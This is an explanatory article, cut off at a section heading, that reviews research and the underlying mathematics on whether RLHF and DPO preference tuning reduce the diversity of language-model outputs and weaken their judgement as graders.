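# Does preference tuning narrow language models' outputs and blunt their judgement as graders?

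## How models are tuned on preferences and how they are used to grade

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further on judgements of which of two answers is better, a step called preference tuning. The judgements come from human annotators or from another language model. The tuned models write answers for users. Researchers and companies also use them as graders, to score essays, compare chatbots and supply judgements for training later models.

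Two criticisms of preference tuning are common in the research literature. The first is that it narrows a model's outputs, so that the model gives much the same answer each time it is asked the same question. The second is that it makes the model a less discerning grader, which gives nearly the same mark to good and mediocre work. Researchers disagree about both, often because they studied different training steps or measured different things.

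### From base model to tuned model

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. The model calculates a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network to make the texts in a very large corpus as probable as possible. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) that this is the same as bringing the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to that of the corpus. Where human writers vary, a good base model's outputs should therefore vary in roughly the same proportions.

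A base model is awkward to use because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented tuned model, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

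The first step towards the second kind of behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on them, so the model learns to imitate those answers. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, and about a million for Tülu 3, where other models wrote most of them. SFT involves no comparison between answers, but it can still make a model's outputs less varied if the answers it imitates cover a narrow range.

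Preference tuning proper starts with pairs. For one prompt, annotators see two answers and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single number. They usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer. The link between the numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

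P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs, where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. This pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

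The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model's score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The training data also tend to omit how much better the preferred answer was. Some annotators record the strength of their preference on a scale, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce this to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the size of the gap, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of that field, describes a variant in which raters can also declare a tie. With plain chosen-or-rejected labels, a single pair doesn't show whether the chosen answer was slightly better or much better. The reward model can recover some of this information across many pairs, because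 annotators split on close calls and agree on easy ones.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They maximise

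average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y that π produces. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was adds log 10, or about 2.3, to this count, and with β at 0.1 that takes 0.23 off its reward. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small β gives the reward more pull. The starting point is typically the model after SFT and not the base model, so the penalty offers no protection to any variety that SFT has already removed.

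Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, and its inventors used that solution to rewrite the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] ).

The first term measures how much the chosen answer's probability has risen since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the formula implies only a 53% preference for the chosen answer, and the loss has barely changed. To reach 90%, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting value.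 This is a large change, though less extreme than it sounds, because it is spread over every token of both answers, which may run to hundreds.

Developers now often add a further stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithms overlap heavily with those of RLHF, but this stage is not preference tuning because nobody judges which of two answers is better.

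A released model has normally been through several training stages, so comparing it with its base model shows the effect of the whole sequence and cannot establish that preference tuning caused a change. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO on about a million preference pairs, then a short run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combined checkable rewards with preference reward models. Lambert also describes a more recent recipe in which developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists.

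Model families with a public checkpoint after each stage allow a cleaner comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses Olmo 3, an open family with two lines that go from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning and a third that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups Llama models and models tuned from them into base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions. This grouping is useful but rougher. For Llama 2, the SFT and DPO versions come from the Tülu project and the reinforcement learning version is Meta's own chat model, so the training data changes along with the method.

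### Measuring how varied the outputs are

Researchers test whether a model has narrowed by giving it the same prompt many times and measuring how much the answers differ. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt. The result depends on the sampling temperature. A high temperature flattens the model's probabilities, while a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. At zero, the model always produces the most likely token. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model to compare them on equal terms, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

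The oldest measure is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. If a model gives four outcomes 25% each, the entropy is log 4, and its exponential is 4, the effective number of outcomes. If it gives one outcome 97% and the other three 1% each, the exponential of the entropy is about 1.2. Entropy works well for a choice among a few options, such as scores from 1 to 10. It is less informative for whole answers, because two answers that differ only by a comma count as different outcomes.

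Researchers therefore examine the text itself. The simplest approach counts distinct word sequences, so answers that reuse the same sequences more often score lower. Raw counts depend heavily on length, so Karouzos and colleagues and Shypula and colleagues use an adjusted version that divides the number of distinct sequences by the number expected if every token were drawn at random from the vocabulary. This measures only wording, so sixteen paraphrases of one idea can score high.

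Researchers usually measure variety in meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a second network computes for a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow, average the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows, and subtract that average from 1. The result, called embedding distance, is near 0 when the answers all make roughly the same point and near 1 when they have little in common. Measures of wording and meaning can move in opposite directions on the same outputs. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of Olmo 3 rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on distinct word sequences between the base and final models, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who saw only the word-sequence scores would have concluded that tuning made the stories more varied.

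Embedding distances are hard to picture, which is the appeal of the Vendi score. Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. The calculation starts from the table of similarities between all pairs of answers, scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1, finds its eigenvalues λ (which then behave like a set of probabilities), and takes the exponential of their entropy:

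Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to the number of answers, when no two have anything in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Sixteen answers in two unrelated groups of eight identical copies score exactly 2, while fifteen copies and one unrelated outlier score about 1.3. The score is easy to interpret, but when researchers compute it from the same embeddings as the average distance, as Karouzos and colleagues did, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

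All these measures can give nonsense high scores, because random tokens are as diverse as text can be. Shypula and colleagues propose counting only variety among acceptable outputs, which they call effective semantic diversity. In their programming tasks, a program is acceptable if it runs without error and returns a value on every test input. Two programs count as different if they return different values on at least one of those inputs. Whether tuning is found to narrow a model's outputs can depend on whether unacceptable outputs are excluded in this way.

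### How a language model grades

A grader is a language model instructed to judge text. In pointwise grading, it is given one text, often with a list of criteria, and returns a score. Shypula and colleagues had a small OpenAI model grade short stories this way, then rescaled its scores to a scale from 0 to 1. In pairwise grading, the model is given two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Karouzos and colleagues used pairwise grading to compute how often each Olmo model's answers beat the base model's answers or a reference summary. For one other set of tasks, they used pointwise grading with a checklist.

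A pairwise grader picks the better of two texts, so it needs no scale and can choose correctly even if it would have given both texts an 8. A pointwise grader scores each text without seeing the others, which requires a consistent standard for what counts as a 6 or an 8. Pointwise grading takes far fewer calls for large collections. Ranking 100 essays this way takes 100 calls, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950.

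Either format can include written reasoning. A widely copied pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, instructs the model to compare the two answers, ignoring their length and order, and to write a short explanation before giving a verdict of A, B or C, where C is a tie. Without reasoning, the model produces the verdict or score first, and a researcher can read the probability of each option directly from the model. With reasoning, those probabilities come after the explanation and depend on it. Once the model has written three sentences in favour of answer A, verdict A is nearly certain. That near-certainty reflects the explanation as much as the two answers, and another sampled explanation might have favoured B.

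The read-out is the rule for turning the model's output into a score. Lambert notes that practitioners commonly set the temperature to 0 to make ratings less variable. This keeps only the most likely score and discards the other probabilities. Another option is to average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Many developers now also use these graders instead of a reward model or human annotators to produce preference pairs for training. The preference data for one line of Olmo 3, for example, included pairs judged by a GPT model. Any bluntness in the grader's judgement can then pass into the next model's training data.

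### Concentration, spread and discrimination

Calling a grader blunt can mean several things. In a made-up example that shows the differences, three graders score four answers whose true qualities are 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale.

| | True quality | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3 | 8 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Second answer | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 2 |
| Third answer | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 9 |
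| Fourth answer | 9 | 8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 0 of 6, all tied | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Concentration is how much of a grader's probability falls on one score when it grades a single answer. If grader A puts 100% on 8 every time, its concentration is complete. Grader B's decimals could come from averaging. For the first answer, it might put 30% on a 6, 60% on a 7 and 10% on an 8, which averages to 6.8 and is a moderate concentration.

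Spread is how widely the scores vary across the whole set of answers. Grader A's scores have no spread, B's have very little, and C's have slightly more than the true qualities do. Discrimination is whether better answers get higher scores. B discriminates perfectly despite its tiny spread. Each of its scores is 6.35 plus 0.15 times the true quality, so anyone who knew those two numbers could recover the true qualities exactly. C puts only half the pairs in the right order, no better than a coin toss. Someone who looked only at a chart of the scores would probably pick C as the most discerning grader.

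Concentration does not determine the other two either. A grader that put 99% of its probability on 3, 5, 7 and 9 in turn would be both highly concentrated and excellent. Grader C might be just as concentrated on its wrong scores. Grader A is useless because it concentrates on the same score whatever the answer.

The word "sharp" can obscure this difference because it describes both concentrated probabilities and a grader's ability to distinguish answers of similar quality. Suppose a model spreads its probability over scores of 6, 7 and 8 before tuning, leaning slightly higher for better answers, but puts 99% on 8 for every answer afterwards. Its probabilities have become more concentrated, but it has become worse at telling answers apart. A measured rise in concentration therefore doesn't show whether grading has improved or worsened, which can only be determined by checking the scores against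 the true order of the items.

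## The view that preference optimisation itself narrows outputs

Several research groups argue that the objective developers optimise in preference tuning makes outputs less varied. On this view, a developer could record people's preferences perfectly, optimise for them perfectly, and still end up with a model that gives the majority's favourite answer nearly every time. The argument rests on a controlled experiment from 2023 and on a short derivation that later papers have extended.

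### Diversity before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a model before and after RLHF. They first trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using SFT on about 120,000 posts and summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and trained a copy of the SFT model against it, with β set to 0.05. Since the RLHF model began as the SFT model, any difference between the two must come from the RLHF stage.

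For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1. They measured variety in wording with the length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences, and variety in meaning with embedding distance. Their third measure used a neural network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A set of summaries scores higher if it contains more contradictions and fewer sentences that follow from each other.

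RLHF made the summaries of a given post much less varied, as measured by wording and by embedding distance. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because accurate summaries of one post have little room to contradict each other. The researchers then pooled one summary of each post to test whether the model wrote similarly regardless of the post. RLHF also reduced variety across posts, but by much less.

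Best-of-16 sampling helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the optimisation. The SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Across posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries in both wording and embedding distance. A reward model that gave higher scores to one style would have narrowed these too, so Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone couldn't explain the drop in diversity.

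The result is clear only for summaries from small models of 2023. Kirk and colleagues found the same trends with OPT, another family of base models, at several sizes, but their initial tests on models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on long answers, and that RLHF models' longer outputs further confused the comparison.

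RLHF also improved quality. GPT-4, used as a pairwise grader, chose the RLHF model's summaries over the reference summaries more often than it chose the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles unlike the training data. This test evaluated one model summary at a time, so it did not show the narrowing, which appeared only when the researchers compared many summaries of the same post.

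Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about language models, has argued for this reason that readers cannot see the loss in a single sample. An example in *Verbalized Sampling* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrates this. They asked a model for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye" and printed three of the results. Any one of them would pass as a competent opening, but in all three a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam discovers her absence.

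### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective given in the previous section. For a single prompt, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where both sums run over every possible answer y. The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is the starting probability of an answer multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

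π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* back in gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one distribution that maximises the objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and recommends treating the procedure as matching a target. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same task as bringing the model as close as possible to π*, which is also DPO's target.

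Z cancels when two answers are compared:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

The exponent is the difference in reward divided by β, so a small β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives the two equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 1, the tuned model's odds are 1.5 to 1, so A gets 60% of the probability, the same as its share of the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98.3%. The table gives A's share for other levels of agreement.

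| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures assume that the reward model's scores keep the scale set by the Bradley-Terry fit. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The same arithmetic would apply to a grader choosing between a 7 and an 8 if its training pairs had included such choices.

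### Majorities and minorities

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) generalise the two-answer result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability after RLHF or DPO is proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

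This can reduce a model's ability to solve problems as well as its range of opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates lead to the true solution, a model that kept the 60/40 split would probably find it within a few attempts. A model that started with an even split and reached the optimum for β = 0.1 would try coordinates only about once in 59 attempts.

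They extend the argument to trivial choices, such as between two synonyms, and expect a tuned model to pick the same word nearly always. Judging by the table, this seems too strong for near-ties. If raters split evenly, the two rewards are equal and the starting model's proportions don't change. A 51% preference becomes 60% at β = 0.1, a modest change, but 98% at β = 0.01.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. Their main point is that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, as in the derivation above. Other researchers had blamed the narrowing on reward models that overfit their data, or on compressing many people's tastes into one score.

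Their analysis also shows why setting β to 1 isn't a general solution. The 60% result depends on the starting model being evenly split between A and B. If the starting model gives A only 20% and 60% of raters prefer A, the optimum at β = 1 gives A 27%. The tuned model under-represents the majority because the penalty carries over the starting model's bias towards B. According to Xiao and colleagues, replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove this bias.

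Whether amplifying a majority is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If 60% prefer one poem and 40% another because their tastes differ, a model that writes only the first kind has lost something valuable. But if 40% misread a factual answer, the model should always follow the majority. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that much of the disagreement in their training dataset, where raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, is probably random error. Where it is, a small β works like a majority vote that cleans up the labels. However, the objective contains no information about which disagreements are errors, so it amplifies the majority in all of them.

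### Raters' preference for familiar text

The argument so far concerns answers that people rate differently, but outputs might also narrow when many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could happen because annotators favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better.

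A base model's probability for a text is a convenient measure of how typical the text is. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + a noise term,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same and cancels, so each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This power is above 1 whenever α is positive. If α equals β, the power is 2, and three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As the power increases, the most common joke's probability approaches 1.

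To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, so that correctness couldn't explain why one answer seemed more helpful. They computed how probable each answer was under two large base models. More probable answers tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. If raters had no such bias, the chance of such a result would be below one in 100 trillion.

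This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable under a base model and more useful to a reader. In that case, part of the measured α reflects real quality.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Putting 0.57 into the formula with β at 0.1 gives a power of 6.7, which would remove almost all variety. But the estimate uses log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, a weight of 0.57 on it equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total for a 100-token answer, and the power falls to about 1.06. That still favours typical text, but much less strongly. An answer that began a million times as probable as another would end up about 2.2 million times as probable.

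### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend the point to reinforcement learning of language models in general. They argue that correct optimisation should narrow outputs under common settings, because the target distribution π* itself has most of its probability in one place. A better training algorithm would only reach that target more reliably.

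They identify two ways this happens. When rewards differ even slightly and β is low, one answer dominates. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 gives the better answer odds of about 22,000 to 1. When rewards are exactly equal, as with two correct solutions that both score 1, the optimal tuned model keeps the relative probabilities left by SFT or pretraining. If the starting model produces one solution a hundred times as often as the other, so does the tuned model, whatever the value of β.

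Many researchers had instead blamed the direction of the KL divergence. KL(π ‖ π*) averages over the model's own outputs, so a model is penalised little for missing an answer it never gives. Textbooks therefore call this direction mode-seeking, meaning that a model that can't match the whole target tends to concentrate on one of its peaks. The reverse direction, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target and penalises omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper on training models to reason, attributes the loss of variety to mode-seeking and proposes a method that approximates the reverse direction.

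The two explanations apply in different circumstances. If a model can represent the target π* exactly, both divergences are zero at the same point, so perfect training ends there in either direction and only the target's shape matters, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue. If the model can't represent π* exactly, the direction determines which part of the target it fails to match. Results from the remedy in *Beyond Mode Collapse* can't show which explanation is right, because the remedy changes both the direction and the target, making an answer's probability proportional to its reward.

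Dymetman works out what happens when the model can't represent its target. He considers the pass-or-fail rewards of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the KL-penalised objective is the same. As β approaches 0, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among right answers unchanged. In theory, then, a tiny β doesn't reduce variety among right answers.

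A real network may be unable to reproduce the filtered model, because it would have to coordinate its choices at every token. Producing one right answer every time is far easier. As β shrinks, the objective puts more weight on being right relative to staying near the starting model, so training favours whichever distribution the network can reach that is right most often. That distribution tends to repeat a few safe answers.

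Dymetman shows this in an example small enough to calculate exactly. Answers are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three tokens, and the 9 of 27 possible answers whose first and last tokens match are right. The model he trains chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no direct way to match the last token to the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three answers that repeat a single token. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on just one answer. At the smallest β he tried, the effective number of answers was about 1, compared with about 7 for the filtered model. The same limited model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but would have given more wrong answers. Dymetman presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and an example this small can't be used to estimate how strong the effect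 is in a large language model.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a similar collapse occurs because an answer can affect the model only when the model produces it, so common answers receive more reinforcement. Suppose a model gives one right answer 30% of the time, another right answer 20% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5, and each right answer has an advantage of 0.5 over that average. In their analysis, each answer's push is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the more common right answer gets 0.15 and the other gets 0.10. The more common answer's lead grows, which increases its next push. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear and the advantages shrink. In this account, the reward term causes the narrowing,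 which the KL penalty only restrains.

### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

The standard reply to this view is that any answer possible before tuning is still possible afterwards, because the formula for π* multiplies each starting probability by a positive number. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a formal result and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

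The mathematics is correct, but it rules out only a probability of exactly zero. In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, answer B keeps 1.7% of the probability. Someone who drew 16 answers, as Kirk and colleagues did, would have about a 24% chance of seeing B at least once. In the 80/20 case, B's probability is about one in a million. Because of how a language model computes its outputs, it gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, including gibberish, so a nonzero probability is little assurance that a user will see a second kind of answer.

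A more practical reply is that developers can raise β. By the formula, a larger β brings the optimum closer to the starting model, which lowers the reward somewhat but should eventually restore the starting model's variety. When Kirk and colleagues tried a higher KL weight, it reduced quality, as expected, but it also reduced the variety of summaries for the same post. This result is a problem for both sides. The penalty didn't reliably preserve variety in their experiment, but the result also suggests that their trained models weren't close to the theoretical optimum, so the formula doesn't fully describe what training produced.

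Training usually stops well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from public information that OpenAI ends training early to limit the bias. They accept that this helps, but argue that it can't remove the bias, because each further step still moves the model towards a distorted target. The percentages in the table are best read as the result of training to the optimum under a given β, not as predictions for a released model.

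### Objectives that preserve more variety

If the objective is at fault, changing it should help. The KL penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y).

H(π) is the entropy of the model's outputs, which rewards variety. The sum rewards answers that the starting model considered probable. A single β controls both, so a developer who wants more variety has to accept a stronger pull towards the starting model. Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy its own weight. With τ for that weight, the optimum becomes

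π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/τ) · exp(r(y)/τ).

In the earlier case, 60% of raters prefer A, but the starting model gives it a probability of only 20%. Ordinary tuning raises this to about 94% with β at 0.1 and 27% with β at 1. Setting τ to 1 and β to 0.1 instead gives A 57%, close to the 60% of raters who prefer it.

The method has the same effect as a temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so one unlikely token can spoil everything after it. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an already tuned model, on a public preference dataset and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. With DPO, the doctor was often called Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety, but also many non-words and fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning with τ at twice β gave similar variety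 with far fewer such errors. Quality began to fall as τ rose further, and the best results came from settings between ordinary tuning and full proportional representation.

Xiao and colleagues go further and remove the starting model from the regulariser. Their method, preference matching, adds only an entropy term with a weight of 1, so that each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)). With this term alone, only the reward would limit the probability of the vast number of possible nonsense texts, so in practice they restrict the method to text that resembles natural language. In their tests, the KL divergence between the tuned model and the distribution implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B (about 29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B (about 41%), which still left a substantial gap in both cases. Because the measure uses the reward model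 as its standard, a low figure does not guarantee that readers would like the answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards and leave the penalty unchanged. Two good answers have equal probability at the optimum if the rarer one's reward is higher by β · log(π₀(common) / π₀(rare)). If the starting model produces one answer a hundred times as often as another and β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.46 for the rare answer makes them equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality, on language tasks and in molecule design. The method needs a rule for which answers are good enough to get a bonus. *Forty Shades of Blue* also rewards diversity only above a quality threshold, since a model could otherwise earn the reward by switching languages or giving irrelevant answers.

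Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in a batch of samples, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one region, while their version found all four. This method is harder to apply to preference tuning. It makes an outcome's probability proportional to its reward, but Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to all of them would leave the preferences they represent unchanged but make every answer almost equally likely. Long answers also rarely repeat word for word, so a developer would need a way to decide when two answers count as the same outcome.

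Zhang and colleagues recovered variety without retraining the model. They asked it for five answers and the probability of each, a prompt they call verbalized sampling. On creative writing tasks, embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Human raters also found the results more varied, and their variety rating for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 on a four-point scale. The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and versions that added a reasoning step or several turns avoided the drop.

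They also tried verbalized sampling on a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at each stage of its training, using a poem-writing task. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop therefore came during SFT, before the model had trained on any preference pairs, but DPO still removed about half of the remaining variety. Verbalized sampling kept diversity at around 30%, so tuning had changed how the model responded to a direct request without erasing its ability to produce other poems.

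## The view that training data decide how much diversity is lost

Zhang and colleagues found two drops in the diversity of Tülu 3's poems. The larger came during SFT, before preference tuning, so the preference objective can't explain it. Some researchers therefore put more weight on the training examples that developers choose. SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, so similar examples should lead to similar outputs, whether or not preference tuning follows.

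Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the main loss of diversity at DPO for stories, at the reward step for other creative tasks and at SFT for reasoning. These studies used different models and training data, so their findings could all be correct for the models they tested.

### A collapse wrongly blamed on RLHF

An influential early account of narrowing was wrong about the training method involved. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by a writer known as janus, compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which was tuned to follow instructions. When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it replied in nearly the same words each time that the question had no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas davinci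 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

Janus argued that a lower sampling temperature did not fully explain this narrowing. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers became nonsense before the opinion in them changed. Janus also changed words partway through an answer and let the model continue. The model usually adapted for a sentence or so, then returned to almost the same ending.

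The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. Janus later added a correction, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF for text-davinci-002. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from early 2023, says that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. This is SFT on examples selected by human ratings. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't cause this model's behaviour, but human preferences may have. If raters consistently favour cautious, balanced answers, a training set made of their favourites will consist mostly of such answers.

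The follow-up compared text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On janus's random-number prompt, the RLHF model did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts, two of them from the original post, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. In another of janus's examples, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator walking out, but davinci, which had no tuning, also had someone leave in six of ten attempts.

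*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* also gives a theoretical reason to expect less narrowing from RLHF than from SFT, which is that RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary SFT doesn't. This is fair for the RLHF stage alone, but the penalty can't preserve variety that an earlier SFT stage has already removed.

Four prompts about random numbers are weak evidence, and a commenter on the follow-up thought they measured the wrong thing. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry and turned every request into greeting-card verse. Next-token entropy can miss this, because a model may have many plausible choices for each word and still end every story at a wedding party, as one RLHF model reportedly did. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole answers. The follow-up's author had tried this but gave up because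 the embeddings put similar answers far apart.

### Two Olmo 3 lines with different data

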